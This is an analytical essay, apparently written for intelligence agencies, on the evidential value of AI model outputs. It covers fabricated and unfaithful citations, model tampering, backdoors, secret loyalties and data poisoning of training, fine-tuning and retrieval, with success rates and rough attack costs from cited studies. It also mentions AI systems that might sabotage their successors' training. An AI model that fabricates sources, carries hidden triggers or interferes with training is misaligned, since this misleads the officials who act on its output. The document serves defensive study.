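Suppliers update and retire their models, sometimes without changing the product's name. Once a supplier withdraws a version, an agency can run it again only if it has its own copy of the weights. Even within one version, settings affect the sources a model gives. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5's references were easier to verify when the model did more reasoning.

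Claims that a model generates from its weights alone are the hardest to cite, because there is no source document to point to. If a user asks for a source anyway, the model produces a plausible reference that may not exist.

### What a reproducible citation would record

| Item | Invented example | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| model and version | Model Q, build 3.2.1 | another version may answer differently |
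| settings | temperature 0.2, high reasoning effort | settings change both answers and references |
| prompt | the full question and any standing instructions | a leading question can produce the answer it suggests |
| retrieved documents | identifiers and exact passages | the collection may change within hours |
| date and time | 4 August 2026, 09:40 | the supplier may alter the service |
| answer | the complete, unedited text | a second run may not reproduce it |

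*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* comes close to this for its two commercial models, giving their exact identifiers, the reasoning effort, the output length limit and the query dates. Such details are easy to lose; the GPT-5.5 paper's acknowledgments, for example, name the AI models that helped with its writing and code but state that the application versions were not recorded.

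A complete record can still be useless to a reader. A research agent, a model that searches repeatedly before writing a long report, may retrieve hundreds of passages for a single question. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that a log of the agent's actions is not enough, and that every key claim should have easily checked links to the specific evidence for and against it. This seems right for intelligence work, where a duty officer may have only ten minutes to check a report.

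### Whether the source exists

Checking a citation means checking whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether the model used it. Suppose a model writes that a factory resumed production in March and cites a delivery record. The record may be real but show only that steel arrived in March. Or it may confirm the claim, even though the model took the claim from an old news article in its training data and added the record afterwards.

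*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the web addresses that ten commercial systems cited. Depending on the system, 5–18% of the addresses did not open, and 3–13% of all the addresses also had no record in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. The paper judges that those with no record probably never existed, though some may have been real pages that the archive never saved.

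The two research agents in the study invented 10.7% of the web addresses they cited, compared with 4.8% for models with ordinary web search. Most of this difference came from Google's agent, which invented 13.3%, while OpenAI's invented 3.5%. All ten systems in the study are now old. The researchers also put a larger set of expert questions to Gemini 2.5 Pro and two somewhat newer models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the 168,021 addresses these three models cited, 8.2% did not open.

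Models do worse when they cite from memory. Naser (2026, *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*) asked ten models for scholarly references without giving them a search tool, then looked for the references in three databases. The share he classed as fabricated ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The older Haiku 3.5 fabricated 48.8%, so newer versions don't always fabricate less. These rates are probably a little high, since a web search found that 8 of 75 sampled "fabricated" references were real.

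Even a low error rate matters in a long report. If each reference has a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others, a report with 20 references has a 64% chance of containing at least one false one (1 − 0.95²⁰).

The existence of a source is also the easiest of the three to check automatically. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing web addresses as they wrote, confirmed dead links fell below 1%, although the tool could not classify another 10–20% of addresses. An agency can check citations to its own files more easily, because software can look up each document identifier before an analyst sees the answer.

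### Whether the source supports the claim

*DeepTRACE* (2025) audited public search engines and research agents and measured their citation accuracy, the share of citations that support the statements they accompany. Accuracy was between 40% and 68% in three AI search engines and 79.1% in GPT-5's research agent. Of the GPT-5 agent's statements, 12.5% had no support in the sources it listed. GPT-5 has since had several successors, whose rates may differ.

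A person can test support by reading the source, but reading every source takes away much of the time that the model saved. Developers therefore use other models as judges. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared eight of them using the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of a judge's positive findings that are correct) with recall R (the share of true positives that it finds):

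F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The best judge scored 0.908 at deciding whether a source was relevant. Scores for deciding whether the source supported the claim ranged from 0.649 to 0.750, and the differences between judges were within the margin of error. If precision and recall were equal, a score of 0.75 would mean that a quarter of the judge's positive findings were wrong and that it missed a quarter of the true cases. The test was deliberately hard, with only 18.4% of the claims supported. Still, a judge that recognises relevance better than support would be poor at catching the kind of error in the ship report, because a cargo manifest is obviously relevant to a claim about cargo, whether or not it supports the claim.

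### Whether the model used the source

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) defines a citation as faithful if the cited document causally influenced the statement. A model can instead write an answer from its weights and then attach a passage that seems to fit, which researchers call post-rationalization.

Unfaithful citations matter to an agency even when the cited passages are accurate. If the agency discovers that an informant such as Curveball was lying, it has to find every assessment that depended on him. With unfaithful citations, it would withdraw some assessments that never used his reports and miss others that did.

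*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) tested for post-rationalization by adding a statement from a model's own answer to a random document and running the model again. The model cited that document in 116 of 936 cases (12%). One objection is that the document then contained the statement, so citing it was not clearly a mistake.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, ran a more careful version. They took just four consecutive words from the model's answer and added them to a passage it had retrieved but not cited, leaving the original source in place. In one case, a model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead.

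The model moved its citation to the altered passage in 9–15% of cases on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and in 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Without the added words, it did not cite that passage for the claim. Three agents trained further with rewards for correct answers did no better overall than the model they started from. All four were small open-weight models, so the rates may not hold for the systems an agency would buy. The experiment also detects only citations that follow matching words, so it would miss any other kind of post-rationalization.

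### Faulty references in official reports

*The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* (George, 2026) describes several government documents with faulty references. Outside researchers examined threat reports by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, and by one count 26 of the 492 footnotes (5.3%) in one report were incorrect. ENISA later issued a revised version that corrected some links. South Africa withdrew its draft national AI policy after journalists found that at least 6 of its 67 academic citations (9%) were fabricated.

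The ENISA figure is weaker evidence about AI than the South African one, because it includes references that were wrong for other reasons. A US government health report that cited nonexistent studies contained a more direct sign of AI use. *The Washington Post* found that dozens of its footnotes included a marker that OpenAI's software leaves in citations.

Outsiders found the ENISA and South African errors because the reports and their references were public. Far fewer people can read a classified assessment, and Directive 206 requires agencies to remove the sourcing before they publish one. An agency therefore has to do the checking that journalists and academics did in these cases.

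### How a false claim gains authority

A false claim can become more convincing each time someone passes it on. Suppose a chatbot writes that a shipment "may include parts suitable for centrifuges". An analyst shortens this to "includes centrifuge parts" and puts it into a standard report that has a serial number but doesn't mention the chatbot. A second agency correctly cites the report by that number in its own report. A third analyst finds the two agencies' reports and rates the claim as confirmed, although both reports depend on the same chatbot answer.

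Scientific publishing shows how often people pass on references without checking them. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates that four large collections of papers gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming that the trends up to August continued. In many papers, a modest share of the references were invented, which suggests that authors accepted a model's mixture of real and invented ones. Peer reviewers do not reliably catch them. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) cites a scan by GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, which found invented references that reviewers had missed in 50 submissions to a leading machine learning conference.

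The same thing can happen inside a single AI system if one agent searches, another summarises and a third writes the report. The third agent may accurately reproduce a summary that is wrong. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) proposes checking each agent separately, and samples about 200 sentences per agent from three open-source systems to find where the mistakes begin.

To catch such an error, a reader needs to know that a model contributed, see which passage supports each claim, and find out whether two reports share an origin. A commander who had seen the claim about nuclear components next to the line from the ship's manifest might well have questioned the claim. But readers often can't open the source. Directive 206 lets analysts omit details that would raise an endnote's classification, as long as people with access to a suitable system can still find the document.

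Readers may also have to act before they can check a report's sources. In a crisis or a small unit's military operation, an agency can issue a report without full sourcing if it adds the sourcing within 30 days. Troops could act on the report, for example by boarding a ship, long before then. Later reviewers may have the report but not its sources. Agencies often keep their own reports permanently, according to MeriTalk, but the minimum for preserving a source that might change or disappear is generally one year.

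### Genuine citations to planted documents

Even perfect citations would not rule out deliberate deception. An adversary could plant a forged delivery record in a collection that an agency's model searches. The model's citation would pass all three tests, because the record exists, it supports the claim, and the model used it, but the claim would still be false. To discover the forgery, someone has to ask who created the record and how it entered the collection.

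## What tampering is and why it weakens a model's evidence

Tampering is a deliberate, unauthorised change to a model, its data, its inputs or its hardware that alters what the model tells its users. One example is planting a forged delivery record in the files that a model searches. *Tampering*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has a slightly broader definition. It covers any intentional, unauthorised act that modifies a system, its components, its intended behaviour or its data, even if users would notice no difference. An intruder who rewrites some of a model's weights without changing any answers has tampered with it only in NIST's sense. A security team should investigate either way, but changes to a model's output matter most here because officials act on that output.

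### Error, bias, drift and theft

Models also give wrong answers when no one has tampered with them. The chatbot's mistake about the Chinese ship was, as far as anyone knows, an ordinary error. A biased model errs consistently in one direction. A translation model might render ambiguous phrases as threats because most of its training examples came from military intercepts. Drift happens when the world changes while the model's weights stay the same, so a classifier trained on older launchers misses a new type.

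A single wrong answer rarely shows what caused it. Over many answers, tampering differs from errors, bias and drift because a person who tampers with a model can choose where it fails, while the other problems occur where the model happens to be weak.

Theft leaves the original model unchanged, so security engineers treat it as a loss of confidentiality and tampering as a loss of integrity. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) argues that integrity gets too little attention. Companies already have a commercial reason to prevent outages, and the research organisation RAND has published a framework for protecting weights from theft, but nothing equivalent exists for secret alterations. Theft can also help with tampering, because a thief can use a stolen copy to work out which alterations would go unnoticed.

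### Tamper-resistant, tamper-evident and tamper-proof

A steel safe is tamper-resistant because opening it without the key takes time and tools. A wax seal is tamper-evident because the recipient will see if someone has broken it, though anyone can break it. Tamper-proof would mean that nobody could alter the object, and a supplier probably could not promise that against a foreign state with years to work on it.

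Banerjee and Aarne suggest storing training data on drives that accept data only once and requiring several people to approve any change, which makes the data harder to alter. They also suggest periodic checks with a hash, a short code that software calculates from a file and that almost certainly changes if any part of the file does. A hash can't stop anyone from replacing a model's weights, but it can reveal the replacement. A matching hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since someone recorded the hash. If an attacker poisoned the training data before then, the approved file already contains the damage and its hash will still match.

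Researchers who work on open-weight models use "tamper-resistant" in another sense. A user can remove such a model's refusals, such as declining to help with weapons, by training it further. Tamirisa and colleagues, in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), tried to make those refusals survive such training. They want to stop the user, who has a copy and is free to alter it. An intelligence agency, by contrast, is the user and wants the model to stay as it is. A supplier could truthfully advertise a model as tamper-resistant in the researchers' sense while leaving its weights on an unprotected server.

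### Cases that test the definition

Suppose a supplier replaces the model behind its service but keeps the product's name. This isn't tampering if the contract allows updates at any time, but it is unauthorised if the contract requires the version the agency approved, even if the supplier meant the update as an improvement. Under either contract, the agency's test results describe a model it no longer uses. Banerjee and Aarne recommend attestation, in which the supplier proves to users which version and standing instructions the service is using.

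Censorship is harder to classify. A developer may train a model to give its government's line on a disputed territory because its home country's law requires it. This is bias by design because the developer authorised it. If a foreign service secretly poisoned another company's training data to produce the same answers, that would be tampering, even though the two models might behave identically. Investigators therefore can't always tell whether somebody tampered with a model by inspecting it. They also need its provenance, the record of where it came from and what people have done to it since. Banerjee and Aarne consider a political lean the least worrying result of a deliberate attack because it appears whenever an evaluator asks about the subject, but they admit that people disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

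Developers may also have an open policy of changing a model's answers but not tell the users affected. In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), warned that Chinese companies were copying American models by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Distillation without permission is closer to theft than to tampering, but the agencies recommended that developers respond by subtly altering their models' answers to suspected copiers, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* and MeriTalk. An unusually high volume of queries is one sign of copying, but an honest contractor could also produce it by putting thousands of documents through a commercial model. The contractor would then get deliberately altered answers, possibly worse ones, without warning.

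None of this is tampering if the developer had the authority to do it. Authority affects who is to blame and whether anyone broke a contract or a law, but it does not make an altered answer better evidence. An agency deciding how far to rely on a model should therefore consider every way somebody could have changed its answers for reasons unrelated to the truth.

### Who could tamper with a model

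Banerjee and Aarne consider foreign states the most likely attackers. States have money, skilled staff and a record of sabotaging industrial systems, though discovery could harm their diplomatic relations or provoke retaliation. A foreign intelligence service can break into a developer's network, recruit an employee or corrupt a supplier.

Employees may also act alone, out of conviction or a grudge. Senior executives can override security controls and give a business reason for unusual access. Junior engineers have less authority, but they handle the training data and weights every day, and this work attracts less notice than an executive's decisions.

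A supplier can pass on a corrupted component knowingly or unknowingly. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can make AI coding agents run an attacker's code. Contractors who label images or maintain servers create a similar opening. A foreign intelligence service that can't get into an agency may find it much easier to get into a small company that labels the agency's satellite images.

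Banerjee and Aarne also list terrorist groups, which they expect to manage only crude attacks such as planting material in public data. They include AI systems that might interfere with the training of their successors, though they thought the models of the time probably couldn't. They leave out ordinary criminals because ransomware and data theft pay better.

### From degrading a model to steering it

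Banerjee and Aarne call tampering that makes a model work badly sabotage, and they expect routine performance tests to reveal most of it. They call using a model to advance the attacker's interests subversion. This includes a general political lean, backdoors that stay dormant until a particular trigger appears, and secret loyalties, in which a capable model would pursue an attacker's goals without any trigger. They regard secret loyalties as the worst long-term threat but not yet a practical one. Backdoors are already feasible. In one of their examples, a drone works normally until it sees a certain marking, then fails to engage the target.

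An attacker can change some of a model's answers while leaving most of them unaffected. Researchers at Eclypsium, a hardware security company, altered the weights of a running model and greatly increased the probability it gave for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, according to Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*. They demonstrated this on a system with certain protections switched off. An analyst who received only the final percentage would have had no obvious reason to doubt it.

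A tampered model can mislead with true answers. *The Rise and Fall of an Intelligence Discipline* (Bruce, 2020), a history of American efforts against foreign deception, includes "true but tailored information" in its definition of deception. A summarising model could quote cables accurately but consistently leave out those that mention a particular missile brigade, and checking the summary's citations would not reveal the omission.

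An attack can come at any stage of the work. *Hiring a Hackable Colleague* (Lievisse Adriaanse, 2024), a master's thesis based on published research, examines attacks during collection, processing and analysis. A pattern painted on a vehicle may fool a drone's image detector, poisoned text may corrupt the software that sorts documents, and a later attack may target an analyst and an AI system together. An analyst who receives the sorted material may be unable to tell that the detector missed a vehicle during collection.

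### Why measured accuracy is not enough

The case against relying on a model because it scored well in tests has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A report is evidence for a claim only so far as the report varies with the truth of the claim.
2. An adversary has reason to break that link in a model that officials act on.
3. Accuracy tests sample ordinary conditions, not the conditions an adversary chooses.
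4. Therefore, measured accuracy alone does not warrant reliance on the model.

A report has to vary with the truth to be useful as evidence. A stopped clock that shows noon is right at noon, but nobody can tell the time from it because it always shows noon. Heuer (1981) makes the same point about intelligence in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*. Analysts tend to ask whether evidence fits the explanation they favour, when they should ask how well it separates that explanation from the others. If a report would look the same whether or not a ship carried nuclear parts, it supports neither view.

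There is public evidence that states see a reason to interfere. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* argues that adversaries will attack the data behind military AI because armed forces increasingly depend on it, and that mixing secret data with commercial and open material makes these systems more useful but also more exposed. Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), a post on a West Point website, argues that the United States should secretly poison its adversaries' AI data. If Americans are openly proposing this, other states have probably considered it too. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* cites research on the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts that tried to get AI models to repeat Russian propaganda. Popular chatbots have cited the network's sites. None of this shows that a foreign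 service has altered a model used by an intelligence agency. States also have little reason to alter models used for some tasks, such as booking meeting rooms.

Accuracy tests can miss a backdoor because the test images may not include its trigger. If a trigger appears in one image in a million, a test on 10,000 randomly chosen images has a 99% chance of containing no example of it (0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). An attacker can make the trigger even harder to find by choosing one that never occurs by accident, such as a specific arrangement of tarpaulins, and using it only on the day it is needed. Banerjee and Aarne think tests that examine only a model's answers are unlikely to uncover a backdoor. More imaginative testing helps, but testers have to guess which trigger the attacker chose.

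Test results alone can't justify trusting a model, because they show only how well it works if nobody has altered it. An agency needs separate grounds for believing that nobody has.

### How the chance of tampering limits the evidence

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a report supports a claim. It is the probability of the report if the claim is true, divided by the probability of the same report if the claim is false. Suppose a model answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether a ship carries nuclear components. Let s be its detection rate, the probability of a "yes" when the components are on board, and let f be its false-alarm rate, the probability of a "yes" when they aren't. Both rates come from tests on an unaltered model.

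Now let t be the probability that an adversary forces the answer to be "yes" whatever the truth. With probability 1 − t nobody interferes and the tested rates apply, so:

P(yes, if true) = (1 − t)s + t

P(yes, if false) = (1 − t)f + t

likelihood ratio = ((1 − t)s + t) / ((1 − t)f + t)

The top of this fraction is a probability, so it can't exceed 1. The bottom is at least t, because the forced answers alone contribute that much. The ratio therefore can't exceed 1/t, however accurate the model is.

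The effect on a decision also depends on the base rate, which is how common the thing is before anyone consults the model. Converting the base rate to odds and multiplying by the likelihood ratio gives the updated odds. If one ship in a hundred of this kind carries such components, the odds are 1 to 99. A ratio of 95 makes them 95 to 99, or a probability of about 49%. The table uses s = 95%, f = 1% and a base rate of 1%, all invented for illustration.

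| Chance of a forced "yes" (t) | Upper limit (1/t) | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the claim is true after a "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 95 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 86 | 47% |
| 1% | 100 | 48 | 33% |
| 5% | 20 | 16 | 14% |
| 20% | 5 | 4.6 | 4% |

The components are so rare that, even with no tampering, a "yes" from this very accurate model is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. With a 5% chance of a forced answer, a "yes" is wrong about six times out of seven.

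When t is 5%, making the model more accurate hardly strengthens its evidence. If engineers cut its false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1%, the likelihood ratio rises only from 16 to about 19, compared with a rise from 95 to 950 when t is zero. Money would then do more good spent on making the model harder to alter than on improving its accuracy.

The formula assumes that the adversary is equally likely to interfere whether the claim is true or false. But an adversary trying to provoke a boarding would not need to interfere when the ship really carried the components. If the adversary forces answers only when the claim is false, the ratio at t = 5% is still about 16 and the limit is still 1/t.

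An adversary hiding something would force a "no" instead. A "yes" would then be as strong as evidence as it was before, but a "no" would be less reassuring. With the same model, a "no" from an unaltered system is about 20 times more probable when there are no components than when there are. A 5% chance of a forced "no" reduces that to about 10 times. An agency therefore has to consider separately who would gain from a false "yes" and from a false "no".

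### Why a second model may not help

A natural precaution is to ask two models and act only if they agree. If their errors are independent and nobody has tampered with either, two "yes" answers have a likelihood ratio of 95 × 95 = 9,025, which raises the probability from a base rate of 1% to about 99%.

Many products are built on the same base model, however, and differ only in their later training. Suppose an adversary has a 5% chance of having altered the base so that both products say "yes". The likelihood ratio for two "yes" answers is then:

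((1 − t)s² + t) / ((1 − t)f² + t) = 0.9074 / 0.0501 ≈ 18

The second model raises the ratio from 16 to 18, and the probability that the claim is true from 14% to about 15%. The ratio's limit is still 1/t, because one alteration can force both answers. If the two models had independent 5% chances of tampering, the ratio would be about 256 and the probability about 72%.

Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy models from several developers and have staff use each model to check the others' work. That is sensible, but models from different developers aren't necessarily independent. Two developers may have trained on the same poisoned web pages, and a company that distilled a rival's model may have copied some of its faults. Banerjee and Aarne also cite research on subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from another model's seemingly harmless output, though only if both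 come from the same base model. An agency that trains a checking model on its main model's answers could therefore pass on a hidden fault.

### Human sources also deceive

The formula applies equally well to a human informant if t is the probability that another service controls what the informant says. Agencies have always used informants even though some lie, and they vet informants and rate their reliability for that reason.

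The history of deception also gives little reason to think human analysts would notice. Heuer cites Barton Whaley's study of 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968. Deception succeeded in 91% of the cases where someone attempted it. In 79% of the cases, the deceiver exploited what the victim already believed. The 91% figure is probably too high, because failed deceptions attract less study, but warnings were present in every case and did not prevent the surprise.

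In one of Heuer's examples from the Second World War, British intelligence had taken control of several German agents and tried to discredit one of them so that the Germans would trust the others more. The Germans kept believing the man was loyal, no matter how blatantly he behaved. Analysts who have found a model useful for two years might similarly explain away signs of tampering.

Some differences make an altered model worse than a dishonest informant. An informant can report only what he might plausibly know, while a model on a shared network can influence thousands of reports on unrelated subjects. Case officers also know they are dealing with a source and can ask him how he learned something. The commanders in the ship case could not question the chatbot because they apparently didn't know about it.

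### Whether corroboration is enough

Another objection is that no agency should act on a model alone, and that tampering matters little if other sources confirm the answer. Independent corroboration does help, because the 1/t limit applies only to the model's contribution. Suppose a port official with no connection to the model also reports the components, and that such a report is ten times more probable if they are on board than if they are not. Even with t at 5%, the combined ratio is about 160, which raises the probability that they are on board from the base rate of 1% to about 62%.

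It is hard to know whether the second source is independent. Heuer notes that people are more confident in a small amount of consistent evidence than in a larger amount that conflicts, and concludes that a deceiver should control as many channels as possible. An adversary who can alter a model may also be able to plant a forged document for an analyst to find. If analysts use the model to search for documents that bear on a claim it produced, the model may also select the corroboration they see.

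Corroboration may also come too late to correct a false impression. Heuer describes experiments in which people kept beliefs after learning that the experimenters had invented the supporting evidence. If an agency discovers in June that somebody altered a model in January, it can withdraw the reports that relied on the model, but officials may still hold the opinions they formed from those reports.

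### Whether anyone can know the chance of tampering

There is no reference value for t, because few attacks on intelligence models are known and successful ones may remain secret. The estimate is also a judgement about one system on one occasion, so an agency could not measure it by counting cases.

Leaving t out amounts to setting it to zero. Analysts are prone to doing this. Heuer reports that people either accept or reject doubtful evidence, then treat what they accept as certain. A rough range for t is better than assuming zero. If an agency can say only that t is between 1% and 5%, it still knows that after a "yes" from the illustrative model, the claim is more likely false than true.

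Setting t too high also does harm. Whaley found ten cases in which detailed military plans reached the enemy before an attack. The enemy accepted all five sets that were fabricated and rejected as fakes four of the five that were genuine. In November 1977 Israeli military intelligence judged that President Sadat's announced visit to Jerusalem was most likely a trick to cover an Egyptian attack.

The CIA went through its own period of excessive suspicion under James Angleton, its head of counterintelligence until 1974. Bruce describes how the belief in a Soviet master plot left the defector Yuri Nosenko under suspicion for a decade and damaged the agency's operations. Afterwards, many officers resisted any suggestion of Soviet deception, even when it deserved consideration. Heuer writes that once an analyst assumes deception, the assumption is "almost immune to disconfirmation", because almost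 any evidence can fit it.

An agency that treated every surprising answer as a sign of tampering would make the same mistake, because it would mostly discard the answers that contradicted its expectations, which are the ones it most needs to examine. An adversary might then achieve as much by spreading a rumour that a model was compromised as by compromising it. Estimates of t should therefore rest on facts that can lower or raise them, such as who had access to the weights, whether the hash matches the approved version and where the training data came from.

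## Tampering through the data a model learns from or reads

In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with a model by planting material in the data it trains on or retrieves. The attacker does not need to alter the model's weights directly or break into the agency's computers. What the attacker can achieve depends on where the material enters.

| Point of entry | Access the attacker needs | What changes in the output | What an analyst would see |
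|---|---|---|---|
| training text | the ability to publish on the web | a hidden response to a trigger, or a slight lean on some subject | nothing unusual, and no source |
| fine-tuning set | an insider, a contractor or influence over user feedback | much the same, but more precisely aimed | nothing unusual, and no source |
| retrieved documents | a way to get a document into the searched collection | answers to particular questions | a working citation to a real document |
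| live inputs | control of something the model reads or a sensor observes | the result for that item, such as a missed vehicle | an ordinary-looking result |

### How planted text reaches a training set

Developers begin by training a language model on text that automated crawlers collect from the public web, much of it from a free archive called Common Crawl. An attacker can publish new pages or add comments to other people's. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often such a comment would end up in a training set. To avoid spamming real websites, they inserted their text into saved copies of pages. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages they scanned. The software that extracts plain text kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of those then got through the filters that remove low-quality pages:

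0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

Roughly one attempt in 750 would therefore succeed. To get 250 poisoned documents into the training set, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting. The estimate is based on one openly published set of filters, and websites that block bots would lower the success rate. Advertisements would not work because their text doesn't appear in the pages that Common Crawl saves.

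### The 250-document study

The figure of 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Earlier experiments had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. That share is enormous for a large model, so poisoning seemed to become less practical as models grew.

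Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text and trained 72 models in total, counting repeated runs and variations. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then random gibberish. They aimed to make the models write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

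They measured the effect with perplexity, which is low for predictable text and high for random text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here n is the number of text fragments and pᵢ is the probability of each fragment, given those before it. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant visibly damaged text. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size finished training with a rise of more than 200, but the attack failed with 100 documents.

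Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models need fewer examples to learn, which may offset the extra clean text. The clean text also seems to have diluted the poison little, because the two smaller models needed a similar number of poisoned documents whether they trained on half or double the usual amount of text. A plausible reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on it doesn't correct the model's response to the trigger.

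The study does not show that 250 documents are enough for models larger than 13 billion weights, for more complicated behaviour, or for a backdoor that has to survive the later training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. In a separate test, a backdoor that switched the model from English to German slowly weakened as training continued on clean text. Anthropic adds in its summary that an attacker's main difficulty was always getting chosen text into the training set, since anyone who could guarantee that one page would be included could simply make it longer. Some retellings omit these limits. ExecutiveGov, for instance, reports that 250 documents can plant a backdoor in a model "of any size".

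### Whether the poison survives later training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor survives later training on clean data. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on poisoned web text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer by issuing commands. The backdoor made an agent issue a command that would download and run a program chosen by the attacker.

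The experiment compared two triggers. One was a string of odd characters, which an attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which would occur on that company's machines without the attacker doing anything. Poison made up 0.1% of the training text. The table gives the share of prompts on which an agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries.

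| Model size (weights) | Company name in a file path | Odd characters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Without a trigger, the agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples. They also did about as well as unpoisoned models on tests of general ability, so an agency that relied on such tests would have approved them.

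However, the attack took far more poison than the gibberish experiment, since 0.1% was roughly 500,000 documents. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents, the odd characters worked on only 1.4% of prompts. The figure of 250 should therefore not be applied to every kind of backdoor.

A general bias planted in a model may be harder to preserve through fine-tuning. Graf and colleagues planted opinions, such as a preference for Boeing over Airbus, in the training text of models with up to 1.3 billion weights. When 0.1% of the text was poisoned, the largest model favoured the planted choice 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Fine-tuning on clean conversations reduced the difference to 2.6 points. In the smallest model, the difference fell less, from 18.6 points to 7.4.

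Larger models thus retained more of a backdoor than smaller models did, but less of a planted opinion. Training on ordinary conversations may weaken a planted opinion by teaching the model to compare things fairly, but leave a backdoor intact because the conversations never include its trigger. The two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure. If this explanation is right, poisoning training text would work better for a saboteur with a narrow target than for a propagandist.

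An attacker's crudest aim is to make a model worse at everything. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures this damage as the relative rise in perplexity on clean text and finds that it depends on both how far training has progressed and the model's size.

Tampering through training data has happened at least once outside the laboratory. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher who calls himself Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could then get past the model's safety restrictions. He worked alone and had no access to the company.

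### Poisoned fine-tuning sets

After the first stage of training, developers fine-tune a model on smaller, more carefully chosen sets of examples. An agency might fine-tune a model on its own reports or on satellite images labelled by a contractor. Outsiders usually can't reach these sets, but they have some influence if a developer trains on users' thumbs-up ratings. Banerjee and Aarne think developers probably vet fine-tuning data less strictly than web text, because developers expect attacks from the public and may underestimate the risk from their own staff.

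In fine-tuning too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success.

Reading through the training examples may not reveal which ones are poisoned. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model judging the training data failed to filter out the poisoned examples even when given a full description of the attack and its effects.

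An agency could also poison its own model by accident. If it fine-tuned a model on 20 years of old assessments, the training data would include claims from fabricators such as Curveball. Withdrawing those assessments later would not remove the claims from the model's weights.

### Poisoned retrieval

In retrieval-augmented generation, the attacker's document doesn't have to influence any training. Many search systems convert the question and each stored passage into lists of numbers, q and d, and score how closely they match:

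similarity = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

A planted passage has to score well enough to reach the model and then lead it to the false answer:

P(success) = P(passage retrieved) × P(model adopts the claim, if retrieved)

An older experiment, PoisonedRAG, succeeded more than 90% of the time with five planted documents for each question, according to the review *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026). The attacker has to anticipate the question, but many intelligence questions, such as who owns a port or where a brigade is based, are predictable.

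InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) describes a study by the British think tank Demos of chatbots that search the open web. Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five AI models to see how they handled claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian organisation founded by the late mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin. About one answer in six supported or amplified the claims, 31% used them without naming the source, and 52% refuted them. In one case, a Mistral model confirmed a false story that senior Ukrainian officials were mining cryptocurrency at state power stations, and cited the foundation as its source.

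These rates are much lower than PoisonedRAG's, but the two tests measure different things. PoisonedRAG used documents written to make a model answer a particular question wrongly, while Demos observed how models handled propaganda already on the web, where they could also find rebuttals.

An agency's internal collection is harder to reach, though not necessarily by much. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief warns about repositories with weak access controls and poorly labelled material. Anyone who can upload a file to such a repository can affect answers for everyone who searches it. Poisoned retrieval has one advantage for the defender, because the document remains visible. Once somebody identifies it as a forgery, the agency can delete it and find out which answers cited it.

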